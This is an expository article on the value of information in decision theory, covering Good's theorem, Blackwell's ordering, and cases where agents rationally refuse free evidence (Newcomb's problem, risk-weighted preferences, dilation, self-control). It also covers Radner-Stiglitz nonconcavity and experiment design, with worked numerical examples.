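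The theorem is demanding because it requires one experiment to be at least as valuable as the other in every decision problem, and for many pairs neither experiment is. For example, a cautious forecaster might always predict rain on rainy days but also predict it on half of the dry ones. If he says "dry", the walker can be certain of a dry day, but if he says "rain", her probability of rain rises only to 0.75. The next table compares him with the original forecaster for umbrellas of different weights. Taking a light umbrella gives her a payoff of 8, and taking a heavy one gives her 2.

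| Payoff from taking the umbrella | Value of the original forecast | Value of the cautious forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the umbrella is light, she would leave it behind only if she were nearly sure of a dry day, and only the cautious forecaster can make her that sure. If it is heavy, she would take it only if rain were very likely, and then she needs the original forecaster. Neither forecaster is more informative than the other, so it makes no sense to ask which one knows more about the weather without saying what the forecast is for.

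With only two states, the choices of whether to carry umbrellas of every weight would be a complete test of whether one signal is more informative than another. Each choice gives a value function with one bend, and Blackwell used the fact that sums of such functions, plus a straight line, can approximate any convex function as closely as one likes. Good's theorem is the limiting case in which one of the signals is pure noise, which is equivalent to having no information.

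### Learning that fits no proposition

So far the agent has had a list of possible signals and has learned which one occurred. But the walker might simply study the sky for a minute and come away more confident of rain, without being able to say what she saw that changed her mind. Skyrms shows that the theorem survives if her present probabilities satisfy what he calls condition M. Given that her probability of rain tomorrow will be q, her probability of rain today must be q:

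P(rain | tomorrow's probability of rain is q) = q.

The same must hold for every other proposition that matters to her decision, given all of tomorrow's probabilities. In effect, she treats the coming change in her beliefs as learning. The philosopher Paul Graves had already extended Good's theorem to the kind of belief change that Jeffrey described, such as the change after glimpsing a cloth by candlelight. Skyrms found that even Jeffrey's restrictions were unnecessary. Her beliefs could change simply because she thinks the matter over, without any outside event, provided she does not know in advance where her thinking will lead.

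In the proof, condition M makes tomorrow's possible probabilities average to today's, so that Jensen's inequality applies. It also lets her accept today the estimate she will make tomorrow of what she will gain. The averaging alone would not be enough. Suppose she thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, and knows that by tomorrow she will be certain of whichever is false. Her future probabilities of rain, 1 and 0, still average to 0.5. The average of V(1) = 5 and V(0) = 10 is 7.5, which is more than the 5 she can expect now. But she would leave her umbrella at home in the rain and carry it in the dry, so today she should expect only 2.5.

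Skyrms also argues for satisfying condition M on the grounds that anyone who violates it is open to a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Say the walker thinks there is an even chance that her probability of rain will reach 0.9, but her current probability of rain, on the supposition that it does, is only 0.6. A bookmaker buys from her, for 0.60, a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, with the sale cancelled unless her probability reaches 0.9. If it does, he sells the ticket back to her for 0.90, and she has lost 0.30 whether or not it rains. He also sells her, for 0.10, a ticket that pays 0.20 if her probability reaches 0.9. In total, she loses 0.20 if it does and 0.10 if it does not. Each bet seemed fair to her when she made it, and the bookmaker knew no more than she did.

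The bets show that her beliefs do not fit together over time, though someone who foresees being drugged may sensibly violate condition M, because she does not regard the change as learning. The condition is also slightly stronger than the theorem requires. Pettigrew reports a weaker one, which Kevin Dorst and colleagues called Total Trust and proved in 2021 to be necessary and sufficient for the theorem. If she supposes that her later probabilities will give next month's rainfall an expected value of at least 5 millimetres, her present expectation under that supposition must also be at least 5 millimetres. The same must hold for every other quantity and threshold.

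### Learning about one's own values

In all these versions the agent knows what each outcome is worth to her. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, consider someone who is unsure of these values and can stop to think before she chooses. They model her thinking as splitting an act into more specific versions. For example, a woman plans to spend her holiday at the coast, which she values at 10, rather than at home, which she values at 8. She has not yet considered whether she would walk or swim there, and her present plan makes the two equally likely.

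London and Mohseni assume that the value she now gives the act equals the value she expects to give it after further thought, a principle that resembles condition M. They also assume that she sees some chance that the two versions will turn out to differ in value. It follows that thinking first has a strictly positive expected value if it is free and the act is the one she currently rates highest.

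Suppose she sees an even chance that both versions will be worth 10, and an even chance that one will be worth 14 and the other 6. The average is 10 in either case, so her present value for the coast satisfies the first assumption. But once she has drawn the distinction she can choose the better version, and she now expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 14 = 12.

Good's theorem guarantees only that the gain is not negative. The stronger conclusion depends on her being able to control which version comes about. If the weather determined whether she walked or swam, the coast would still be worth 10 to her in both cases, and she would gain nothing by thinking about it. The result also concerns thinking that gives her a clearer view of commitments she already has. London and Mohseni set aside experiences that change what a person cares about, such as those philosophers call transformative.

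### What the theorem assumes

Pettigrew shows that the theorem still holds if the agent is unsure which decision she will face, provided that she also revises her beliefs when she finds out, since learning which decision it is may itself be informative. The remaining premises are easy to overlook because they hold in so many ordinary cases.

- She ranks acts by their expected payoff. The proof adds up contributions from different signals, and someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcome, for example, may not be able to add them in this way.
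- Learning is free and leaves the states and her options as they were. "Free" rules out costs in time and missed opportunities as well as money, as Ahmed and Salow stress. Skyrms recalls a comedy film in which a man who has to keep a match dry lights it to make sure.
- She expects to revise her beliefs properly and then to choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion from every experiment and then picks the worst act available.
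- Nobody else responds to what she learns. Her payoff u(a, θ) depends only on her act and the state, so the entries in the walker's table are the same whether or not she looks at the forecast. If the stall owner raises the price of his umbrellas when he sees her checking her phone, they are not.

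## When a lone decision maker would refuse free information

Good's theorem has exceptions even when nobody else responds to what the agent learns. Some are easy to explain. A man who lights his match to check that it is dry, for example, uses up the match. In harder cases, the agent could get true evidence for free and expects to reason correctly from it, but would still pay to avoid it. Either her decision rule is bad, or it is sound and she has good reason to prefer ignorance.

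### A look into Newcomb's box

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969, an agent sees $1,000 in a transparent box next to an opaque one. She can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. An experimenter has already predicted her choice. He put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that one, and otherwise he left it empty. Suppose he is right with probability 0.9 whichever she chooses, and her payoff is the money she gets.

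In evidential decision theory, which Jeffrey developed in 1965, the agent evaluates each act using the probabilities of the states given that she performs it. Taking one box is good evidence that the million is there, so that act is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. Taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty, so that act is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. An evidential agent therefore takes one box. Causal decision theorists object that nothing she does now can change what is in the box. They use the same probability of the million for both acts, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever that probability is.

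In Skyrms's version, the experimenter offers her a free look inside the opaque box before she chooses, and warns her that his predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. If she looks, she will know what is in the box, so her choice will no longer be evidence about it, and she will take both boxes whatever she sees. But before looking, she regards taking both as a sign that the opaque box is empty. Looking is worth $101,000 to her and not looking is worth $900,000, so she would pay up to $799,000 to keep the box closed.

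A table like the one for the umbrella shows where Good's proof fails. Each entry is the amount that one possible content of the box contributes to the evidential value of an act.

| | Million there | Box empty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 900,000 | 0 | 900,000 |
| Take both | 100,100 | 900 | 101,000 |

In Good's proof, the agent who looks gets the largest entry in each column. The largest entry in the first column is for taking one box, but an agent who has seen the million compares 1,000,000 with 1,001,000 and takes both boxes. The same state has different probabilities in the two rows, so the largest entry in a column no longer shows which act she will choose.

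Causal decision theory does not have this problem, as Skyrms shows for its main versions. In one of them, which Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed, the agent considers what would happen if she were to perform each act. Each state then determines the outcome of every act, as in Savage's theory, and Good's proof applies unchanged. Other versions allow an act to have several possible outcomes in the same state. If K is a state, A an act and C an outcome, the value of A is

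U(A) = Σ_K P(K) Σ_C P(C | A, K) u(C, A, K).

The inner sum is the average value of A in state K, and it replaces u(a, θ) in Good's proof. The proof works if learning changes only the probabilities of the states, and not how good each outcome is or how likely it is given the act and the state. Information is free, by definition, if getting it doesn't change how good the outcomes are. Their likelihood given the act and the state stays fixed if K includes everything outside the agent's control that affects the chances. A causal agent gains nothing by looking into Newcomb's box, since she takes both boxes anyway, but she has no reason to refuse.

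Jeffrey and Ellery Eells tried to stop evidential theory from recommending that an agent refuse free information. An agent who is about to take one box knows it, and that knowledge might already tell her everything the act could tell her about the prediction. Taking both boxes would then look better. Jeffrey called an act ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent expects to perform it. If she may choose only ratifiable acts, she takes both boxes from the start and loses nothing by looking. Skyrms doubts that her knowledge would have this effect. Even if it did, he argues, she would still have to decide whether to take it into account, and an evidential agent may expect to do better by ignoring it. Requiring ratifiability would then conflict with evidential theory.

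An evidentialist can also reply that causal agents sometimes refuse free information. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on “Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information”*, notes that Patrick Maher's proof of the theorem for causal decision theory covers only "non-symptomatic" observations, in which deciding to look is not itself evidence about the state. Suppose a predictor has written down whether an agent will turn over a card that she knows is blank. He is right nine times out of ten whether she turns it over or not, and she gets 1 if she correctly guesses what he wrote. She gives herself a 0.1 chance of turning the card over, so her probability that he wrote "turn" is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If she turns it over, she will become 90% sure that he wrote "turn" and guess that. If she leaves it alone, she will guess "leave". By her current probabilities, the first guess has a 0.18 chance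 of being right and the second a 0.82 chance, so a causal agent refuses to look. An evidential agent expects 0.9 in either case and doesn't mind looking.

For an evidential agent, looking into Newcomb's opaque box is evidence that it is empty, just as taking both boxes is, because people who look go on to take both, and people who take both usually find the opaque one empty. Her refusal to look therefore adds little to the original dispute over whether to take one box or two, because anyone who accepts the case for taking one should also want to avoid a look that would make her take two.

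### Giving more weight to the worst outcome

Good's proof also assumes that the agent ranks acts by their expected payoff, which some careful people may not do. *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (Buchak 2010) argues that it can be rational not to look for more evidence before a decision if the risk that the evidence will mislead outweighs the likely gains. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) explain Buchak's theory of risk in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*. The agent starts from the worst payoff an act could bring, then adds each possible improvement multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(x) = x, this gives the ordinary expected payoff. If r(x) = x², a probability of one half counts as only a quarter, so the worst outcome matters more.

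Suppose a bet pays 1 if a proposition H is true and −1 if it is false, while declining it pays 0. The agent's probability for H is 0.9, and she uses r(x) = x². The worst outcome is −1, and she has a 0.9 probability of getting 2 more than that, so betting at once is worth −1 + 0.9² × 2 = 0.62.

She could first see a free signal that is right 85% of the time, whether H is true or false. The signal is favourable with probability 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78. Her probability for H then rises to 0.765/0.78, or about 0.98, so she bets. If the signal is unfavourable, her probability falls to 0.135/0.22, or about 0.614. Betting would then be worth −1 + 0.614² × 2 ≈ −0.25, so she declines.

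| | Probability of −1 | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet at once | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| See the signal first | 0.015 | 0.22 | 0.765 |

If she sees the signal first, she does better than −1 with probability 0.985 and gets 1 with probability 0.765. The plan is therefore worth −1 + 0.985² + 0.765² ≈ 0.555, which is less than 0.62. She would pay up to about 0.065 not to see the signal.

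Someone who maximises expected payoff would value the bet at 0.8 now and at about 0.23 after an unfavourable signal. She would bet in either case, so the signal is worth nothing to her and she doesn't mind seeing it.

Buchak attributes the refusal to the possibility that the evidence will mislead. With probability 0.135 the signal is unfavourable although H is true, and the agent gives up a payoff of 1 by not betting. With probability 0.085 it is unfavourable and H is false, and she avoids losing 1. Before she sees the signal, planning not to bet if it is unfavourable adds 0.160 to the value of her plan by reducing the risk of −1, but takes away 0.225 by reducing the chance of 1. She would therefore rather bet whatever the signal shows, but once an unfavourable signal has raised the probability of losing from 0.1 to about 0.39, she will no longer want to.

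Preferences that many people find natural can also lead to such refusals. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that Campbell-Moore and Salow restate with a hundred equally likely tickets and smaller prizes, in dollars.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lottery B | 0 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Lottery C | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
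| Lottery D | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B because A is safe, but prefer D to C because neither of those is safe. No one who maximises expected payoff can have both preferences, however she values money, because tickets 12–100 pay the same in A as in B and the same in C as in D, and the two choices are otherwise identical. An agent who squares her probabilities and counts each dollar equally can have both, since she values A at 1,000 and B at 990.10, but C at 12.10 and D at 20.

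Now suppose she can find out, before choosing between A and B, whether her ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, B becomes worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653, and she switches to B. If it is not, A and B pay the same. Finding out is therefore equivalent to choosing B, and she would give up as much as $9.90 to remain ignorant.

Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, showed that a lone decision maker would refuse free information under a very wide range of decision rules. Under the economists' axiom of independence, someone who prefers lottery Y to lottery X should also prefer the mixture "Y if the die shows six, otherwise Z" to the mixture "X if the die shows six, otherwise Z", for any third lottery Z. Suppose she violates the axiom by preferring Y to X but the mixture with X to the mixture with Y. Before she picks a mixture, she can learn for free whether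 the die shows six. If it does, she will choose Y, and if it does not, she will get Z. She declines the information because accepting it gives her the mixture with Y, while declining it gives her the mixture with X, which she prefers.

The argument does not depend on any particular formula for risk. Given some standard assumptions about preferences, independence implies that a person maximises expected utility, so only expected-utility maximisers never turn down free information. Wakker presents this as an argument for independence. He considers the objection that he has assumed the agent approves in advance of the choices she foresees making, which is almost the same as assuming independence. He replies that she only has to foresee her later choice, and may disagree with it but be unable to prevent it.

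This reply also suggests a way to avoid refusing the information. The philosopher Edward McClennen thought that a rational person can adopt a plan and carry it out even when it no longer looks best, which he called resolute choice. A resolute agent could see the signal about H and bet regardless, for a value of 0.62, so she would have no reason to refuse the signal. Campbell-Moore and Salow call this a somewhat trivial way to save the theorem. Another drawback is that after an unfavourable signal she has to accept a bet she then values at −0.25, when she could decline it and get 0.

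Buchak also suggested that a person who is right to avoid evidence for practical purposes may still be wrong to do so as an inquirer. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue against this. An inquirer wants accurate beliefs, and new evidence may leave her beliefs further from the truth. If it is rational to give the worst outcome extra weight when money is at stake, they see no reason why it should be irrational when accuracy is at stake. They leave open whether to conclude that avoiding evidence can be good inquiry or that this attitude to risk is irrational. Anyone who finds Allais's preferences reasonable must either accept that refusing free information is sometimes rational or defend resolute choice.

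### Imprecise probabilities

The walker put the probability of rain at exactly 0.6, but people often cannot give a single figure. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler considers a ticket that pays 100 euros if Germany wins the next football World Cup. He would pay at most 10 euros for it and would sell it for no less than 90. He interprets these prices as a range of probabilities for a German victory, from 0.1 to 0.9.

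He then adds a fair coin, in an example he takes from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld. Let F be the proposition that either Germany wins and the coin lands heads, or Germany does not win and the coin lands tails. If g is the probability of a German victory, the probability of F is 0.5g + 0.5(1 − g), which is 0.5 whatever g is. His probability for F is therefore precise. But if he sees heads, F is true exactly when Germany wins, and its probability could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. If he sees tails, F is true exactly when Germany does not win, and the range is the same. Either result makes him less sure what probability to give F, an effect known as *dilation*.

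Suppose he has a bet that pays him 1 euro if F is true and costs him 1 euro if it is false, and he can get out of it for 50 cents. He uses Γ-maximin, a rule that compares acts by their expected payoff under the least favourable probability in his range. Before he sees the coin, the bet has an expected payoff of 0, so he keeps it rather than pay 50 cents to get out. Once he has seen the coin, whether it landed heads or tails, the least favourable probability of F is 0.1. The bet is then worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.80, so he pays to get out. He would therefore pay up to 50 cents to avoid seeing the coin.

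The problem here comes more from the decision rule than from the range of probabilities. Under a more permissive rule, he may choose any act that is best for at least one probability in his range. After seeing the coin, he may keep the bet, which is best if F has a probability of 0.9, or pay to get out, which is best if F has a probability of 0.1. He might still refuse to look, because he does not know which he will do, but the rule does not force him to pay. Grünwald and Halpern propose another remedy in *When Ignorance is Bliss*. They argue that someone with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring evidence, even when it is relevant.

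### Infinitely many signals

Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld asked in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008) whether a rational person would ever pay not to learn something. They considered sets of probabilities and single probabilities that are *merely finitely additive*. Ordinarily, if the possibilities on an infinite list exclude one another, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti required this only for finite lists, partly so that someone could consider every whole number equally likely. Each number must then have probability zero, because equal positive probabilities for enough numbers would add up to more than 1.

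A simple case shows how this can make information harmful. A fair coin toss decides which of two machines will print a whole number. The first prints 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. For the second, all whole numbers are equally likely, so each has probability zero. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the first machine printed a given number n is

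0.5 × (1/2)ⁿ / [0.5 × (1/2)ⁿ + 0.5 × 0] = 1.

The agent now thinks the two machines equally likely but knows that seeing any number will make her certain that it came from the first. Suppose she can take a bet that pays 1 if the first machine printed the number and costs her 2 if the second did. Its expected payoff is now −0.5, so she turns it down and gets 0. If she sees the number, she will take the bet, so she would pay up to 0.5 not to see it.

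Her posteriors do not average back to her prior, because the probabilities of the second machine's signals add up to 0 instead of 1.

Skyrms excludes such cases by requiring that an agent not be certain to lose even if she can make infinitely many bets, and this agent would be certain to lose. She considers it fair to pay 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if the second machine printed the number. For each n, she also considers it fair to give away a ticket that pays 1 if the second machine printed n. If the second machine printed the number, she collects 1 and pays out 1, and if the first did, she collects and pays nothing. Either way, she loses the 0.50 she paid for her ticket. De Finetti could reply that no one makes infinitely many bets, but no one reads from a machine that can print infinitely many numbers either. If there were a largest number the machines could print, each machine's probabilities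 for the individual numbers would have to add up to 1, and the theorem would apply.

### When the agent cannot ignore what she learns

The evidential agent, the two bettors and the reader of the printed number would have no reason to refuse free information if they could look and then act as if they had not. Savage based his case for free observations on this possibility, writing in a passage Wheeler quotes that "the person is free to ignore the observation". Sometimes she can't ignore it, because learning has changed the world or changed her.

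The choice of states matters because the theorem assumes that the decision maker's choice does not affect their probabilities. A student's chance of passing an exam depends on whether she studies. If she gave "pass" and "fail" fixed probabilities, she would conclude that studying is a waste of time. Suppose passing is worth 10 to her and studying lowers her payoff by 3. With probability 0.5 she would pass anyway, with probability 0.4 she would pass only if she studied, and with probability 0.1 she would fail regardless. Her choice does not affect these probabilities, so the theorem applies if we take these three possibilities as the states. Studying is worth 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6, and not studying is worth 5. If she could learn which kind of student she is, she would study only if it made a difference, for an expected payoff of 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 7.8. The information would therefore be worth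 7.8 − 6 = 1.8.

Redefining the states does not help if learning itself changes the chances. Suppose a nervous speaker does well with probability 0.8 if she does not know the size of her audience. Her chance rises to 0.9 if she learns that it is small and falls to 0.5 if she learns that it is large, and the two sizes are equally likely. A good speech is worth 10, a bad one 0, and cancelling 4, so she will speak whichever size she learns. Finding out gives her an expected payoff of 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = 7, while not knowing gives her 8. She is right to avoid finding out. This is no objection to Good's theorem, which assumes that information is free, because here finding out lowers her average chance of doing well.

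David Kelsey raised a related case in the commentaries to which Sobel contributed. Someone might decline a test for a gene that would kill him at about 40 because he does not want to spend the years until then knowing he has it, even if the result would not change anything he did. Kelsey thought Wakker was committed to calling this refusal irrational. Wakker answered that the knowledge seems to change how good the person's life would be, and if so, it belongs among the payoffs.

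Thinking can also leave an agent worse off. Skyrms imagines a demon who has predicted which of two boxes an agent will choose and put money under the other. She will boil him in oil if he chooses at random. Whenever he is about to take one box, he realises that the money is probably under the other. If he might never make up his mind, he should choose at once. Good's theorem does not cover his case, for the same reason that it does not cover an endless series of free observations.

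In other cases the agent expects to believe the wrong things. Skyrms borrows a villain from science fiction, Khan, who is about to put a worm into a prisoner's brain that will make him draw the opposite conclusion from every experiment. If the walker had such a worm, she would leave her umbrella at home after a forecast of rain and carry it after a forecast of dry weather. The forecast would then reduce her expected payoff from 5 to 3. Ulysses has the same worry about the sirens. He is now nearly certain that the rocks near their island are dangerous, but he expects their song to convince him otherwise. In symbols,

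P(the rocks are dangerous | his later probability of this is below 0.1) > 0.1.

This violates condition M, just as expecting to be drugged would. In Homer's story he has his men tie him to the mast so that he can hear the song but cannot steer towards it.

An agent may also expect to believe the right things and still act against her present wishes. Suppose a man must decide tomorrow whether to start an exercise programme. The effort has a disutility of 3, and the programme has a 0.7 probability of bringing a health benefit worth 10. Today he values the programme at 0.7 × 10 − 3 = 4. He knows that tomorrow, when the effort is immediate, he will count the later benefit at half its value. He will still exercise, because the halved expected benefit of 3.5 exceeds the disutility of 3.

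A free test would change the probability to 0.9 or 0.5, each equally likely. At 0.9 he will exercise, which he now values at 9 − 3 = 6. At 0.5 the expected benefit will count for only 2.5 tomorrow, so he will stay at home, although today he values exercising in that case at 5 − 3 = 2. He therefore expects 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3 with the test and 4 without it, so he would pay up to 1 to avoid it. If he could commit himself today, the test would neither harm nor help him, because he now thinks he should exercise whatever the result.

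## How much to pay and how much to learn

An agent who meets the conditions of Good's theorem never has a reason to pay to stay ignorant, but she still has to decide what a source of information is worth to her and how much of it to buy.

### The highest price worth paying

The most a decision-maker should pay for an experiment is the price at which she is indifferent between buying it and acting without it. If she can subtract the price from her payoff, that maximum price is the value of information. No experiment is worth more than perfect information. The traveller at the crossroads is 80% sure of her road and gets 100 at the right place and 40 at the wrong one, so perfect information is worth 12 to her.

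Suppose now that the only person in sight is a guide who is right with probability q, whichever road is the right one. If she always follows his advice, she ends up on the right road with probability q instead of p, and her expected payoff changes from pr + (1 − p)w to qr + (1 − q)w. The difference is

(r − w)(q − p).

She should pay up to this amount if q is greater than p. Otherwise she does at least as well by ignoring him, so his advice is worth nothing.

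A guide who is right 90% of the time is worth 60 × 0.1 = 6 to her, half as much as one who is never wrong. If 50 yards of field again take 1 off her total, she should walk as far as 300 yards to ask him. A guide who is right 75% of the time is worth nothing to her, because she would carry on whatever he said. Even if he told her she was on the wrong road, her probability of being on the right one would only fall from 0.8 to 0.2/0.35, or about 0.57.

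An agent who is risk averse about money has to find the price c at which buying the information, and then acting on it with c dollars less, gives her the same expected utility as acting without it. She cannot just subtract a price in dollars from her utility. Suppose an investment is equally likely to gain $20 or lose $10, and an investor who cares only about expected money can find out beforehand which it will do. Without the information, he invests anyway and expects $5. With it, he expects $10, so he should pay up to $5 for it.

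A more cautious investor has the utility u(x) = 1 − 2^(−x/10) for a gain of x dollars, so each extra $10 adds half as much utility as the $10 before. Without the information she stays out, because investing has an expected utility of (0.75 − 1)/2 = −0.125 and staying out has 0. If she pays c for the information, her expected utility is

1 − 0.625 × 2^(c/10).

This equals 0 when c is about $6.78, so she should pay more than he should. If the possible loss is $30 instead of $10, he stays out as well, and the information is worth $10 to him but still only $6.78 to her. In the first case, the information leads her to make a good investment that he would have made anyway. In the second, both would be paying a fixed sum for a chance of profit, which appeals less to her than to him.

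De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, convert a utility gain G into money with the formula −(1/R) ln(1 − G), where R measures risk aversion. For the cautious investor, G = 0.375 and the formula gives $6.78, the same as her buying price. The two match only because her expected utility without the information is zero. In general, G must first be divided by one minus that expected utility to get the buying price.

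### Why a little information is often worth nothing

One guide who is right 75% of the time is worth nothing to the traveller, but two may be worth something. Suppose their errors are independent, and she must choose how many guides to ask before hearing any answers. If she asks two, she changes roads only if both tell her to. The probability that she is on the wrong road and both tell her to change is 0.2 × 0.75² = 0.1125. The probability that she is on the right road and both tell her to change is 0.8 × 0.25² = 0.05. Asking both is therefore worth 60 × (0.1125 − 0.05) = 3.75.

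| Number of guides | Value of asking them all | Added by the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 4.31 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 6.42 | 2.11 |
| 5 | 6.84 | 0.42 |

She asks two guides if each charges 1.80 and none if each charges 1.90, and no price would lead her to ask exactly one.

In 1984, the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a similar and very general result, that under certain conditions the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero. Information that is useful in larger amounts must then have increasing returns over some range, whereas each additional unit of most goods is worth less than the last.

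This can happen even when every piece of evidence leads the agent to act differently. For the weather forecaster who announces a probability, Ramsey's expression gave a gain of k(1 − k)(r − s)², where r and s are her two possible posteriors. If the two results are equally likely (k = 1/2) and d is the distance between r and s, the gain is d²/4, so its rate of increase, d/2, is zero at d = 0. A small change in her belief changes her announcement only slightly, and her old announcement was already nearly right.

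Suppose she can buy any distance d at a fixed price per unit. Because her prior is 0.6, d can be at most 0.8, which would give her posteriors of 1 and 0.2. The full 0.8 gives a gain of 0.16, or 0.2 per unit, and any smaller amount gives less per unit. She therefore buys the full 0.8 if the price is below 0.2 and nothing if it is above.

*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) describes the consequences for markets: demand for information jumps as its price falls, nobody buys small quantities, and people tend to specialise in producing it. The paper also sets out the conditions of the original theorem, which covers finitely many states and signals. Let t be the amount of information, with t = 0 meaning none. The probability of each signal in each state must change smoothly with t near zero. As t shrinks to zero, the agent's best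 act after every signal must also approach the same act, a₀.

The core of the argument is short. Close to t = 0 she does almost the same thing whatever she hears, and since a₀ was already her best act without information, small adjustments to it gain her almost nothing. The only other effect of a little more information is to change how often each signal occurs. Write π′(s|θ) for the rate at which the probability of signal s in state θ changes. The effect on her payoff is

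Σ_θ μ(θ) u(a₀, θ) Σ_s π′(s|θ).

In each state the signal probabilities always add up to 1, so their rates of change add up to 0, and the whole expression is zero.

The conditions can fail in ordinary cases. If the walker's probability of rain is exactly 0.5, she is indifferent between taking her umbrella and leaving it. News that is equally likely to move her to 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε is then worth 5ε, however small ε is. De Lara and Gossner find all three patterns in one insurance problem, in which a homeowner decides whether to buy a policy with a fixed fee and, if so, how much cover to take. If her probability of a loss is well below some threshold, she does not insure, and slightly bad news would not change her mind, so a small amount of information is worth nothing. At the threshold, the value of the information is proportional to ε. Above it, she adjusts the amount of cover, and the value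 of the information is proportional to ε², as it was for the forecaster.

The result also depends on how one measures the amount of information. Suppose the forecaster watches a noisy gauge that drifts upwards if it is going to rain and otherwise does not drift. De Lara and Gossner note that over a short time the spread of her posteriors grows with the square root of the time she has watched. Her gain grows with the square of the spread, so it is proportional to the time. For someone indifferent between two acts, however, the gain per unit of time grows without limit as the watching time approaches zero.

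Someone waiting for a rare event, such as an alarm, will probably hear nothing in a short time, but if the alarm goes off, her belief changes a great deal. The first second of waiting therefore has a positive marginal value even if her mind is firmly made up, provided the alarm would change it.

*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition that depends only on the source of information. In effect, if the expected distance between posterior and prior shrinks faster than the amount of information, the marginal value of information at zero is zero for every decision maker. Otherwise, some decision maker will find the first small amount worth having.

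### A laboratory test

The Radner–Stiglitz result leads to the surprising prediction that a promise of free information can make people buy more information. Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* with 156 students in Guatemala and California. Students had to guess whether a jar was red or blue, with each colour equally likely. The jar held 60 balls of its own colour and 40 of the other. Each student saw four randomly drawn balls for free and could buy up to five more, at a price per ball that varied at random between 0 and 100. A correct guess earned 1,000 experimental dollars and a wrong one 300.

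The researchers varied when the students saw the free balls. Suppose a student has already seen all four free balls, and three are red. Her probability that the jar is red is 9/13, or about 0.69. She needs at least three more balls to change her guess, because two can at best leave her undecided. At a low price, her best plan is to buy all five, which together are worth about 30. If she maximises her expected earnings, she buys only when a ball costs less than about 6.

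Another student has seen two red balls and knows that she will get two more free balls after deciding what to buy. Her probability is also 9/13, but one extra ball is now worth about 15, because together with the two free ones it could change her guess. She should buy it at any price below that.

As predicted, the promise of free balls made students more likely to buy. Among different students, 53.5% of those still expecting free balls bought at least one, against 34.5% of those who had seen all four. When the same students faced both arrangements, the figures were 40.8% and 31.3%. Also as predicted, the promise reduced purchases among students whose free balls had left them evenly divided between the colours. For these students, the first purchased ball is worth 70 if no free ones are still to come, but only about 24 if four are.

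Students nevertheless bought information far too often. With prices spread evenly between 0 and 100, students who followed the thresholds of 6 and 15 would have bought in about 6% and 15% of rounds. Aycinena and colleagues measured the students' attitudes to risk and found that risk aversion could not explain the difference. The students guessed the majority colour about 95% of the time, so they were not simply confused. They seem to have understood when information was more useful but overestimated its value, or perhaps they enjoyed finding out.

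### An agent who designs her own experiment

The traveller has to take the guides as she finds them, but a researcher can often decide what kind of test to run. Economists model this by letting the agent choose any set of posteriors that average to her prior, at a cost that rises with how far they are spread. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Making Information More Valuable*, uses costs of the form

average of c(posterior) − c(prior),

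where c is a strictly convex function. If c(x) is x², the cost is the variance of the posterior.

Suppose an agent gets 1 for correctly guessing which of two states is true and 0 for a wrong guess. If m is her belief in the first state, her value function is V(m) = max(m, 1 − m). Let her information cost be twice the variance of her posterior. Choosing c(x) = 2(x − ½)² gives exactly this cost, because it differs from 2x² only by a linear term, which averages out. She therefore wants the average of

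N(x) = V(x) − 2(x − ½)²

over her posteriors x to be as high as possible.

For x above one half, the slope of N is 1 − 4(x − ½), which is zero at x = 0.75. The graph is symmetrical, so it has two peaks of 0.625, at 0.25 and 0.75, and dips to 0.5 between them. If her prior lies between the peaks, she can reach the highest possible average by learning until her belief is exactly 0.25 or 0.75. If her prior is outside that range, every experiment costs more than it gains her. At 0.8, for example, the tangent to N lies above the rest of the graph, so spreading her posteriors would lower the average.

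At a prior of 0.7, she ends up at 0.75 with probability 0.9 and at 0.25 with probability 0.1. In either case she then guesses correctly with probability 0.75, a gain of 0.05. The variance is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.45² = 0.0225, so the cost is 0.045 and her net gain is 0.005.

| Prior | Probability of ending at 0.75 | Gain | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
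| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.105 | 0.045 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| 0.8 | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

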